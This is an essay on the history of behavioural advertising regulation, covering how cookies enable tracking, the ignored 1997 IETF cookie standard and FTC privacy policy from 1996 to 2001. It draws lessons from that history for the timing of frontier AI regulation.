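# What the late regulation of online advertising suggests about when to regulate frontier AI

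## How online tracking works and what its history is said to show

Behavioural advertising uses a record of what a person has done online to choose which advertisements to show them. It developed on the web from the mid-1990s, as part of a wider advertising industry that pays for much of the free news, email, search and video people use. Lawmakers, standards bodies and browser makers have tried to set rules for it almost from the start. Some rules came early and others late, and companies ignored several of them.

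Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite online advertising, or the social media it financed, as a case in which governments waited too long to regulate. The word "late" needs some care, because the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, three months before DoubleClick, an early advertising network, incorporated. The United States has never passed a general federal privacy law.

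### One cookie, two websites

The web runs on a protocol called HTTP, under which a browser asks a server for a page, the server sends it and the connection closes. The protocol is stateless, so the server handles each request as if it were the first from that browser. This made online shops hard to build, because the server could not keep track of a shopper's basket from one click to the next. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, devised the cookie to solve this problem. Netscape shipped it without telling users and at first gave them no way to refuse it (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*).

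Kristol (2001), who co-edited the first formal cookie standard, describes how cookies work in *HTTP Cookies*. The server adds a cookie, a short piece of text that is often only a number, to its reply. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back unchanged with every later request to the same server. It returns a cookie only to servers in the domain that set it, so a bookshop cannot read an email provider's cookies.

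Suppose a reader opens an article about running injuries on a news site. The headline and text come from the news site's own server, but the page also contains an instruction to fetch an ad image from an advertising company's server. The browser contacts that ad server for the first time. The ad server sends back the image and a cookie containing the number 7301, and logs that browser 7301 loaded an image on that article.

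An hour later, the same reader looks at trail shoes on a shoe shop's website. The shop's page also loads an image from the ad server. The browser already has a cookie for that server, so it sends 7301 with the request, and the server adds a second line to its log. The advertising company now has a record that one browser visited both the news site and the shop, even though neither site has read the other's cookies. When the reader opens a weather page the next morning, the company can show an ad for trail shoes there.

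The cookie that keeps the reader logged in to the news site is a first-party cookie, because the site the reader is visiting stores it. A third-party cookie is a small identifier that another site, usually an ad server, stores in the reader's browser. Technically, the two are the same kind of file.

*The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* describes how a DoubleClick banner on an ESPN page set a cookie that DoubleClick could read again when the same person visited the New York Times. Such arrangements were ordinary by 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that a network company often chose and delivered the banner ads on a site. According to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing of the same period, the networks could record pages viewed, time spent, search terms and purchases, even if the user never clicked on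 an ad.

A cookie identifies a browser, not a person, so two people who share a computer account may look like one, and someone who uses two browsers looks like two. The log contains a name only if the reader gives one somewhere and a company connects it to the cookie's number. Companies can also track people without third-party cookies, by matching their first-party cookies with each other's or by recognising a device from its settings, plug-ins and installed fonts, which is called fingerprinting. A rule that covers only third-party cookies does not stop either method.

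### Why companies track, and why defaults matter

Zuiderveen Borgesius estimates that people click on a web advertisement between one and five times for every thousand times it appears. Many advertisers pay per click, so an ad network earns more from the same space when it better predicts which ads people will click, and more data should improve those predictions. Contextual advertising, the older alternative, places ads according to the content of the page, such as car ads on pages about cars, and doesn't require records about individual people.

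Twenty years after the first banner ads, it was still unclear how much more behavioural ads earned than contextual ones. An industry-sponsored paper found that behavioural ads cost advertisers about 2.7 times as much as ads placed at random, but it did not compare them with contextual ads. Not all publishers gained from tracking. An editor of The Atlantic complained that networks could set a cookie on the magazine's readers and then sell access to them on cheaper sites. Claims that "the industry" depends on tracking are therefore too broad unless they specify which part. Kristol wrote that without third-party cookies an ad network could still deliver ads but would lose a business model built on profiles.

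Much of the regulatory argument concerns defaults, meaning what a product does if the user changes nothing. An opt-out rule allows tracking until the person objects, while an opt-in rule forbids it until the person agrees. In the example, a browser that accepts third-party cookies by default will return the number 7301 to the ad server until the reader finds the setting and turns it off. A browser that refuses them by default will return the number only if the reader turns the setting on. Both browsers offer the same choice, but the results differ enormously because hardly anyone touches the setting. One of DoubleClick's founders objected to a default of refusal for this reason, saying that "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default."

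The available numbers fit that prediction. Kristol cites a count of more than a billion page views in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. He cautions that some users had never heard of cookies, some did not mind them, and others gave up because the controls were too crude to let them accept shopping-basket cookies while rejecting tracking cookies. The low rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of what people want. And when so few users change the default, whoever sets it has a great deal of power.

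### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, control is possible but too little is known about the harms to justify it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the second half of his statement: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

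Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* illustrates the first half with motor cars. A Royal Commission studied their dangers in Britain in 1906 and concluded that the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and rules to reduce them face economic and political obstacles that did not exist in 1906.

Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable rather than always acting early, for instance by keeping several technical options alive and by preferring many small units to a few large and expensive ones. The dilemma is also not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control often catches up. Regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they succeeded. Such efforts worked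 best where the technology was new and the mechanism of harm familiar, as with exhaust gases. They worked less well where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define. Tracking seems to present the first difficulty, since a log of page visits does little harm until somebody uses it, and general-purpose AI seems to present the second.

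Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models in March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. The report, which California's governor requested in September 2024, also repeats an international expert panel's warning about an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared. This is Collingridge's problem again, with the added worry that capabilities may jump suddenly.

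### Five claims about timing

People who draw lessons from the history of technology regulation make at least five separate claims, often two or three at once. For all five, an early rule means one in place before an industry's revenue depends on the practice it governs.

1. **Rules are cheap before an industry depends on a practice and costly afterwards.** Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, gives the political version. A new technology opens a brief window in which many kinds of rule could pass, and the window closes as interest groups and social norms form around the technology. Fracking and e-cigarettes, his examples, had no powerful organised defenders at first. Robertson, in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*, likewise warns that late regulators meet "an entrenched constituency", and Bernstein (2006), in *When New Technologies Are Still New*, wrote of such windows for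 privacy in particular.

2. **Good early rules persist.** Bommasani and colleagues hold this view when they urge policymakers to build safety into early designs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers support from civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers built backup systems into the equipment and operators made caution part of training and routine.

3. **Badly designed early rules persist too.** CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from a Washington think tank, observes that many software liability rules have stayed as they were in the internet industry's infancy. It also describes the deadlock over Section 230, the US provision that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Democrats and Republicans both want to change it, in opposite directions. Technical rules can last in the same way: West and Wilander (2020),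 in *Cookies*, a draft revision of the cookie standard, concede that cookies have "historical infelicities" that weaken security and privacy, and that websites use them widely all the same.

4. **Making no rule lets industry practice become the norm.** The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier are its best-known advocates in the AI debate. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, call the absence of regulation the biggest mistake made with social media. The trade press says something similar about advertising: Digiday's *Lessons for AI from the ad-tech era* remarks that it is not easy to retrofit an entire industry.

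5. **Waiting gives better-informed rules.** Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows from finance theory to argue that there is value in not passing AI bills yet. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, stresses how little anyone can foresee. Robertson accepts the point for the first stage of a product's life, when the market is small and a rule would protect few people anyway.

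Claims 1 and 5 are the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma and can both be true. When to regulate then depends on whether the difficulty of acting grows faster than knowledge improves. Wansley tries to avoid the choice between acting early and waiting to learn more by letting agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they run experiments on it, so that regulators can still act on what they learn.

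Claims 2 and 3 both imply that the first rules will last, and they differ only on how good those rules will be. Anyone who uses claim 2 to argue for regulating quickly therefore needs a reason to think the first rules will be good. Claim 4 is that inaction is not neutral.

Historical evidence can weaken each of these claims. A late rule that changed an established practice at modest cost would weaken claim 1, and an early rule that companies ignored would weaken claims 2 and 3. Claim 4 would be weaker if an unregulated industry had dropped a practice that its users disliked. Claim 5 would be weaker if a rule that followed years of study was no better than the one it replaced.

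### The California report's case from internet security

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest historical argument for early action on frontier AI. Their central idea is path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. Their evidence comes from internet security. The internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Warnings came early, including a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000.

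In 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Prosecutors won the first conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the underlying weaknesses remained. By 2002, when a military-sponsored study re-examined the network, commercial providers, rights holders and millions of users had built on the old design. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had become locked in: they lasted because changing them had become too costly, even though engineers knew of better designs.

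The story is good evidence that an early technical design can stay in use after the conditions it suited have changed. It is weaker evidence about what a better policy would have achieved, because nobody can observe the more secure internet that might have existed, and the report grants that the open design made the network's benefits possible. The report's estimate of the damage is also hard to use. It gives a figure of "millions of dollars" a year, but the next sentence puts consumer losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would mean hundreds of billions. The report also acknowledges that frontier AI differs from the internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and keep more control over its release.

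Advertising is a separate test, and probably a closer one for claim 1. Insecure protocols persisted mainly because replacing them was laborious and required many parties to move together. Third-party cookies were hard to replace for the same reasons, but there were also companies that depended on them for income and could hire lobbyists. If the worry about AI is that developers will become too rich and too useful to regulate, the history of an industry that defended its revenue is more relevant than the history of a worm.

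### Early limits, and the objection from disagreement

Sanders and Schneier write that when commerce came to the internet, users had no easy way to make tiny payments for a web page and were unwilling to subscribe, so advertising was the obvious way to earn money. In their account, advertising led to personalisation, and personalisation led to ever more surveillance, because a platform that can describe its users in detail can charge advertisers more. They expect AI chatbots to face the same pressure, except that a user may be unable to tell a recommendation from a paid placement in the middle of a conversation. They say "it's not too late" with AI, and their remedies include limits on where companies may use it, disclosure of training data, stronger antitrust enforcement and publicly owned AI systems.

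A year later Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, named privacy as one of four decisions that society got wrong with social media and now faces again. Their evidence is that American companies limit data collection and ask for consent under threat of heavy fines, but only with their EU customers. Sanders and Schneier urge action before "the consolidation of power" makes it too late, which restates claim 1.

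Applying this argument to frontier AI raises two difficulties. First, the business model that Sanders and Schneier blame was already in place when social media adopted it. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, twelve years after the first banner advertisement, so even a rule made when social media was new would have come late for tracking. Second, Sanders and Schneier are mainly concerned with consumer products and the firms that sell them. Some frontier AI rules address different dangers, such as help with building weapons, where no advertiser is involved and the pressure on developers comes from elsewhere.

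ITIF disputes the premise that early regulation of social media would have produced a better online world. People disagree about what "better" means, including whether to ban data collection for targeted advertising if users would then have to pay for a subscription. Even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it. Congress is still stuck on whether a privacy law should override state laws, whether individuals should be able to sue, and whether consent should be opt-in or opt-out. ITIF doubts that legislators could have settled these questions twenty years ago, when they knew less, if they cannot settle them now. It adds that rules often fail to work as intended, and that regulating AI too soon could make the United States lose ground to China.

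The objection is stronger against calls for "regulating early" that don't say what the rule would have been than against a specific proposal, such as a browser that refuses third-party cookies unless the user asks for them. Delay can also create disagreement, since some companies that now oppose an opt-in rule did not exist, or did not yet rely on tracking, when the choice first arose. ITIF itself says that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago. It remains unclear whether any body with the power to act in the 1990s or soon after could have agreed on a rule that people would still defend today.

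## The 1997 cookie standard that browsers ignored

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, did agree on a rule early. In February 1997, when DoubleClick was thirteen months old, it published a cookie standard under which browsers would refuse third-party cookies unless the user turned them on. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the two main browsers, left third-party cookies on by default, and they largely ignored a revised standard in 2000 as well.

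Kristol, a Bell Labs engineer, led the work and tells its history in *HTTP Cookies*, and many of the emails survive in public archives. His account is that of a participant who wanted the standard to succeed and could only infer the browser makers' motives.

### How a privacy rule got into a technical standard

The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone may join a working group's mailing list. A group moves forward on "rough consensus", which means it must hear every objection but need not satisfy all of them. A steering group of experienced engineers then approves the text, and an editor publishes it as a numbered Request for Comments, or RFC. The IETF cannot force anyone to follow the resulting standard.

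Netscape released cookies in September 1994 with only an informal description by Montulli. In April 1995 engineers on a public mailing list began to discuss alternatives. Brian Behlendorf suggested that the browser, not the server, should create the identifier and pick a new one each time the user started the program. Kristol proposed a similar but simpler mechanism, with controls that let users inspect what a server had stored, and recommended that browsers discard this data on closing. That December Larry Masinter, who chaired the IETF's working group on HTTP, asked the rival proposers to agree on one design. Their sub-group grew from three people to eight, including Montulli, and planned to finish within about a month.

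The sub-group at first liked a new, simpler mechanism, but soon chose Netscape's cookies because browsers and servers already used them and any replacement would have had to work alongside them. Fifteen months after the first release, the basic design was already hard to displace, even though no advertising network had defended it. The sub-group could still decide what browsers should do with cookies.

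In a conference call on 19 December 1995, the engineers considered using only on-screen warnings to protect privacy, according to minutes preserved by the sub-group's note-taker (Hedlund, 1997). One of them compared this to showing a "Delete this file?" dialog box without explaining what deletion will do. They agreed that informing the user would not be enough.

Around the same time, the engineers began to worry about cookies that arrive with images. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, had worked out that a company could use them to profile people, and he persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would object. The EU's new data protection directive also seemed to require informed consent for it. The engineers were only dimly aware of advertising networks, so they were trying to prevent a theoretical misuse rather than attack a business they knew.

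Their first public draft, in February 1996, contained the rule that later caused the trouble. The rule depends on whether a request is "verifiable", meaning that the user can see where it will go before the browser sends it, as when someone hovers over a link and reads the address. A request for an image that loads automatically is "unverifiable", because the browser sends it before the user knows the address. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), the version published as RFC 2109, barred browsers from using cookies in unverifiable requests to other domains. Browsers could offer a setting to override the rule, as long as the setting was off by default.

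If the reader's browser had followed the standard, it would still have fetched the ad from the ad server and displayed it with the article about running injuries, but it would have thrown away the cookie containing the number 7301. When the reader reached the shoe shop, the ad server would have had no number to match.

### Seven months to write, seven to publish

The text was essentially complete by July 1996, and another seven months passed before publication. The market changed a great deal in the meantime.

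| Date | The standard | The market |
|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | The sub-group starts work | Netscape dominates; Microsoft's browser barely exists |
| January 1996 | | DoubleClick incorporates |
| February 1996 | First public draft restricts third-party cookies | |
| June 1996 | Working group's last call for comments | DoubleClick first comes up in the group's discussions |
| July 1996 | Working group sends the text to the steering group | |
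| December 1996 | Steering group approves it | |
| February 1997 | The IETF publishes RFC 2109 | Microsoft has 20–30% of browser users; ad networks are common |

Advertisers did little to cause this delay, and some of it came from trying to make the rule stricter. One commenter, Paul Grand, complained in August 1996 that the rule "hurts web commerce", and a member of the steering group replied that being unable to track users would not hurt advertising services much. After two months of silence, the steering group asked for changes in October because it thought the draft too lenient. The draft treated reading a page's source code as one way to check where requests would go, and the steering group doubted that this was good enough for ordinary users. Kristol and two colleagues negotiated a compromise, the steering group asked for one more small correction, and the text was published eleven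 weeks after it was approved.

Holtman had meanwhile found a serious technical flaw. The new standard added extra fields to the cookie, and the two browsers handled unfamiliar fields differently. Netscape's browser read the first item as the cookie's name and value, while Microsoft's read the last item it did not recognise. In Holtman's test, Microsoft's browser returned the cookie's expiry period instead of its contents. Because Microsoft's share was growing, the working group had to start revising RFC 2109 almost as soon as it appeared, which gave opponents of the privacy rule a chance to reopen it.

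### The advertising networks object

On 13 March 1997 Kristol spoke to Dwight Merriman, the DoubleClick founder who predicted that 99% of people would leave the default unchanged. Kristol (1997) told the working group that he had promised Merriman nothing, but would revise the text if the consensus favoured a change, "however late in the game it is".

Merriman (1997) posted his case the same day. He wrote that networks used cookies to count how many different people saw an ad, limit how often each person saw it, and match ads to interests. The largest websites could still do all three with their own cookies, but networks could not, and smaller sites relied on networks for their advertising income. He also questioned whether users needed protection from third parties, since no image appears on a page without the site's permission. He reasoned that a trustworthy site would choose reputable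 partners, and that if a site was untrustworthy, the user's mistake was trusting it.

Others extended the argument about small sites. Madere (1997), at DejaNews, an online service that carried advertising, predicted that sites too small to build their own ad systems would go out of business. Goland (1997), at Microsoft, thought the rule would put only "a very small bump in the road" of data collection. He wrote that networks would give each site a program to relay requests to the networks, and that small sites would bear the extra cost of carrying the traffic.

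Hedlund replied within hours. The sub-group had meant to block this use of cookies unless a user deliberately enabled it. He called it "deplorable" that DoubleClick was asking to change an agreed standard for commercial gain, and said the company had built its business on "a loophole". Other engineers argued, as Kristol later did, that networks could still deliver ads without third-party cookies.

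That reply was correct about interest targeting but did not adequately address Merriman's other two purposes. An advertiser who buys space on car pages and has no use for profiles still wants to know how many people saw the ad and to avoid showing it to the same person forty times. A network without third-party cookies would have done both jobs worse than a large site could. The group could have looked for a narrower exception for counting viewers and limiting repeat views, although a server can also use a cookie that does either job to build a profile, and the browser cannot detect whether it does.

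The networks also felt that the IETF had ambushed them. The process was open, and Kristol had advertised the draft on a security mailing list the previous July in *cookies and privacy* (1996), but the networks did not know that engineers were writing a rule that affected them. Kristol later conceded that the group had perhaps been remiss in not telling them, and added that it had known little about them either. Early rules generally have this problem. The sub-group met almost no resistance in early 1996 partly because the businesses its rule would affect were new or did not yet exist, and when they arrived they had no reason to regard the bargain as theirs.

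The rule also had supporters outside the IETF. A group of consumer and privacy organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International, endorsed RFC 2109 in a letter of 7 April published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1997).

### A harm nobody could yet point to

When people asked Kristol at the time whether he knew of any actual privacy violation, he had to say no. The dangers were hypothetical as far as he knew, though he did not expect anyone responsible for a violation to admit it. People already knew about the tracking itself. In a February 1997 exchange that Rubenstein forwarded, one engineer complained that banner services such as DoubleClick were already using images to follow people across sites, but nobody could show that the resulting records had hurt anyone.

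Behlendorf, who had started the 1995 discussion, now thought the rule was premature. In a message that Goland circulated, he argued that a network could profile people well enough for many purposes using their internet address and browser type. His own view had changed within a year, which he took as a sign that it "may be too early" to put policy into protocols. He suggested that browsers should ask before accepting any cookie and let users save an answer for each site.

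This is the knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the advice to wait had some force. But the engineers had identified the mechanism correctly. Holtman had reasoned from the design of cookies that a company could build profiles and later connect them to names. In 2000, DoubleClick's plan to do this with the records of Abacus Direct, a database marketing firm it had merged with, caused a public row. Four years of waiting confirmed the prediction but did little to improve the rule the engineers had drafted.

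### Certified cookies and the deadlock

The March argument ran to 69 messages in seven days before Masinter called a halt and invited the critics to write an alternative. Jaye (1997), an engineer at the advertising technology company Engage, had acknowledged in the debate that cookies could be abused. He now proposed "certified cookies".

Under his scheme, a company that wanted to set a cookie would first obtain a digital certificate that identified the company and stated how it would use the information. The company would send this certificate with the cookie. The browser would check that the certificate was genuine, compare the stated use with the user's preferences, and then accept the cookie silently, reject it, or ask the user. Private auditors would check that companies used the information as they had stated.

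The working group liked the idea as an addition to the default ban, so that browsers would refuse any third-party cookie without a certificate. Advertisers at first saw no need to ask permission, but they became more receptive as the threat of government regulation grew, because the proposal offered an alternative to an all-or-nothing block. Users could have accepted cookies that limited how often they saw an ad and refused cookies that profiled them, which the default ban alone did not allow. But the proposal required certifying agencies, auditors and new browser software, none of which existed, and it did not specify browsers' default preferences. If Merriman was right about defaults, those preferences would have determined which cookies nearly all users accepted.

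Control over cookie privacy was already moving away from the working group. In April, Netscape (1997) described new cookie technology in comments to the Federal Trade Commission and promised to include the improvements in coming versions of its products. In late May, a newspaper reported that Netscape and other companies would propose a privacy standard that preserved marketers' ability to target people. Masinter (1997) wrote, "I think that marketing has won over in the cookies battle." A day later, Masinter explained that the working group was unlikely to reach a credible consensus on privacy because the companies behind the announcement were not active in the group. By then, the World Wide Web Consortium, a separate standards body, had started work on P3P, a format for machine-readable privacy policies.

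By August 1997 the group was repeating the same arguments. Kristol removed the privacy rule from the draft so that the group could finish the technical part, and put it back in February 1998. He expected another fight and even tried to provoke comments, but none came. By then people on the mailing list had asserted that neither Netscape nor Microsoft would implement the standard. Opponents probably stayed silent because they had no need to defeat a rule that would not affect them.

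The draft then spent more than two years with the steering group, which again wanted stronger privacy guidance and eventually issued a companion document. Tracking grew in the meantime. EPIC reported that DoubleClick received 5.3 billion requests for ads from about 6,400 websites in December 1998, and that 45.8% of American internet users visited a site in its network that month. When RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, Kristol and Montulli (2000) stated the rule more bluntly than before, writing that a browser "MUST disable all cookie processing" in any unverifiable request to a third party unless the user had chosen otherwise. Montulli had left Netscape by then, and the major vendors largely ignored the document.

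### Delay or incentives

Kristol offers evidence for two explanations of this failure. One is that the IETF took too long and lost its chance. The other is that a voluntary standard could never have bound companies whose paying customers wanted targeted advertising.

Delay may explain why the standard failed. Over the fourteen months to February 1997, a rule that hardly anyone had opposed became one that the ad networks saw as an attack on their livelihood. If browsers had begun refusing third-party cookies in July 1996, when DoubleClick was six months old, it and its rivals could have designed their services around the restriction. Online shops were also investing in software that used the old cookies, which made them less likely to switch to a new format.

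But Netscape could have changed its default at any time in 1996 without waiting for the IETF, while it dominated the market and the ad networks were small. Its engineer Montulli was in the sub-group from the start and co-wrote the text, which was public from February of that year. Kristol notes that companies often implement a standard before it is final. Netscape later gave users a setting to block third-party cookies but left it off by default.

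The decision to accept third-party cookies by default is the best evidence that browser makers ignored the standard because of their incentives. A browser can refuse these cookies without any change to websites or agreement with a competitor, so the incompatibility between the two browsers cannot explain the default. Kristol's explanation is commercial. Netscape and Microsoft gave their browsers away to win market share, so the users whom the rule protected paid nothing for them. The two companies sold server software to businesses that ran websites, and those businesses wanted income from advertising networks, most of which wanted to target ads. Goland had warned in March 1997 that browser makers would disregard rules of this kind. An employee of one major vendor told Kristol that the company would never support the standard and asked why he bothered to continue.

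Incentives therefore explain the browsers' inaction better than delay does, although delay strengthened those incentives. In early 1996 Netscape had little to gain or lose from refusing third-party cookies, so a finished standard might have persuaded it to do so. By 1997, refusing them risked offending its customers.

The online advertising industry was still small. DoubleClick lost $3.2 million on revenue of $6.4 million in 1996, according to CNNMoney's *DoubleClick shares soar* (1998), and its revenue reached $30.6 million the following year. An industry of that size could not have overpowered a determined regulator, but it did not have to, because the only two companies that could put the rule into effect had their own reasons not to. This qualifies the claim that rules cause little disruption before an industry depends on a practice. RFC 2109 would have caused little disruption by any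 later standard, yet it failed because the IETF had no authority over those two companies. Nor does an early rule persist merely because it is early, since the IETF's rule never took hold while Netscape's original default lasted.

European law did not require browser makers to follow the standard either. The sub-group had assumed they would respect European privacy expectations and give everyone the same protection. "Evidently we reasoned wrong," Kristol wrote. The 1995 directive imposed duties on those who processed personal data, so a company that only supplied the browser could leave the default as it was.

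### The standard that described what browsers did

In 2011 the IETF replaced RFC 2965 with RFC 6265, in which Barth (2011) set out to document how browsers and servers really used cookies. He dropped the new format that Kristol's group had designed. He described third-party cookies as a particular worry for privacy, and noted that some browsers restricted them but that servers could often work around the restrictions. The standard nevertheless endorsed no policy of its own and left browser makers free to experiment.

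In his message of March 1997, Merriman had listed four alternatives to the default ban. The last was to explain the risk in the specification and "let the browser designer choose", which was the IETF's position fourteen years later.

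## United States, 1996 to 2001: a privacy law for children and self-regulation for adults

Unlike the IETF, the FTC could take companies to court. But it could act only against unfair or deceptive practices, which in privacy cases mostly meant broken promises. A website risked a lawsuit if it ignored its own privacy policy, but was fairly safe if it published none. To demand more, the FTC needed a law from Congress. In June 1998 it asked for one to protect children, which Congress passed that October. Congress never passed the law that the FTC requested in May 2000 to protect everybody else.

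### One survey, two recommendations

The Clinton administration set the direction of US policy in July 1997 with *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade. For privacy it preferred self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, often to avert a law. But it said government might have to do more if industry failed, and it was particularly worried about children.

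In March 1998 FTC staff surveyed more than 1,400 websites, in six samples, to check industry's privacy practices. The FTC used the main sample of 674 sites to represent US commercial sites. In that sample, 92% of sites collected personal information, 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The staff also visited sites aimed at children, 212 of them according to the news site Tech Monitor, and the FTC found that 89% collected personal information from children.

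The results were poor for both adults and children. The FTC asked Congress to require parental consent before websites collected information from children aged 12 and younger, as The Tan Sheet's *Web privacy* reported. But the agency postponed a recommendation for everyone else, and it soon told Congress that industry deserved more time.

A year later, disclosure had improved. Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, found in March 1999 that 65.7% of sites posted some statement about their information practices, a result the FTC welcomed. But only about 10% touched on all four "fair information practices", which government agencies had recognised since 1973: notice of what a site collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own record, and security. A majority of the commissioners again gave self-regulation more time.

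During this wait, spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $1.9 billion in 1998 and $4.6 billion in 1999, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Not all of this money depended on tracking, but each year of waiting gave more companies a reason to defend tracking.

### DoubleClick buys a file of names

DoubleClick completed its merger with Abacus Direct in November 1999 (EPIC 2000). Abacus held five years of buying records on 88 million households, including names, addresses and incomes, according to Stanford's *DoubleClick and Internet Privacy*. DoubleClick's own records came from about 1,500 websites and identified people only by their cookie numbers.

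To join the two files, DoubleClick had to learn the name of the person using a numbered browser. Suppose the reader in the earlier example orders the trail shoes, and the shop sends the advertising company the reader's name and address along with the number 7301. The company can look up the address in the catalogue file. It then has a single record of what a named person reads, buys and earns.

The plan contradicted DoubleClick's existing privacy policy. According to ClickZ's *DoubleClick's Double Edge*, the policy had guaranteed that the company would never link browsing data directly to individuals, and the contradiction led the FTC and state attorneys general to take an interest. In March 2000 DoubleClick dropped the plan. Its chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, called it a mistake and promised to wait "until there is an agreement between government and industry on privacy standards" (Los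 Angeles Times, *DoubleClick Cancels Plan to Link Net Users’ Names, Habits*, 2000). The FTC closed its inquiry in January 2001 without bringing a case.

Public anger and existing law had stopped the plan within months, which opponents of a new law could cite as evidence that it was unnecessary. But the FTC's leverage came from a promise that DoubleClick had chosen to make. A rival that had made no such promise could have merged the same files with much less risk of FTC action.

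The agreement that O'Connor wanted arrived in July 2000. DoubleClick and seven other companies had formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) the previous November and negotiated a set of principles with FTC and Commerce Department staff. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) sets out what they required:

| What an advertising network wanted to do | What the principles required |
|---|---|
| Profile a browser by number, without a name | Notice in the website's privacy policy and a way to opt out |
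| Join a name to browsing data collected from then on | Prominent notice where the person enters the name, and a way to opt out |
| Join a name to browsing data it already held | Opt-in consent |
| Use named medical or financial data, sexual behaviour or social security numbers for profiling | Not allowed |

The principles permitted much of what DoubleClick had just abandoned, as long as a network used only newly collected data and let people opt out. For ordinary tracking by number, they kept the default that Netscape had chosen in 1994, so the ad server could keep logging browser 7301 until the reader found the opt-out link in a privacy policy.

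Commerce Secretary Norman Mineta said the principles would be "effective and meaningful" once fully implemented, while EPIC objected to them in a letter to the Senate, according to E-Commerce Times' *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation*. Privacy groups had played almost no part in the talks. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a critical review for the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, says that some groups saw a mock-up eight days before publication, after seven senators had asked the FTC to include privacy groups. The ad networks had themselves complained in 1997 that engineers wrote a rule without them.

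### Five commissioners and a law for adults

By then the FTC had asked for legislation. In February and March 2000 its staff ran another survey, and this time they read what companies promised in their privacy policies.

| | Random sample (335 sites) | Busiest sites (91 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal identifying information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
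| Addressed all four principles at least in part (share of sites that collected such information) | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a privacy programme | 8% | 45% |
| Allowed third-party cookies | 57% | 78% |
| Told visitors about them (share of sites that allowed them) | 22% | 51% |

The scoring was generous. A site earned credit for access if it let people correct a single item, often just an email address, and the staff did not check whether sites kept their promises. Some policies contradicted themselves. In its policy, one company invited customers to write in if they wanted its email, and in the next sentence told them to write in if they didn't.

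In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring consumer websites to follow all four principles, with an agency to write the detailed rules. The majority argued that voluntary efforts could not make the whole market follow the standards of its leading companies. It also argued that distrust was holding back online trade and cited an estimate that privacy fears had cost retailers as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999.

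Commissioner Orson Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he pointed out that no industry's self-regulation had ever covered every member, so no survey result could have satisfied the majority. He also disputed the report's account of progress. The 2000 survey set a higher standard than Culnan's, and on the closest comparable measure, the share of sites addressing all four principles had risen in a year from 10% to 25% in the broad sample and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites. He complained that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. He argued that people who disliked a site's policy could shop elsewhere, and that the FTC could already sue companies that broke their promises.

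Swindle was right that disclosure was improving quickly. But his remedy of shopping elsewhere worked better against a shop that sold its customer list than against an ad network, because visitors can't avoid a site over a practice it doesn't disclose. Most third-party cookies in the survey came from networks that profiled people, and 78% of the sites in the random sample that allowed third-party cookies did not mention them.

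Thomas Leary took a middle position. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he supported a law requiring better disclosure, both online and offline. In a statement attached to the FTC report on profiling that July, he objected to a legal right to refuse profiling and still receive the same service, because people who refused would "free-ride" on benefits that other people's data had made possible. He still joined the majority in a 4–1 vote for a law on profiling, and Swindle dissented again.

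The July report praised the NAI's principles and asked for "backstop legislation" to support them. The NAI's members accounted for more than 90% of network advertising, but only a law could bind the remaining 10%, new companies, and members that dropped out. Swindle replied that the majority could not even identify the 10%, and that asking for a law would discourage the industry from regulating itself.

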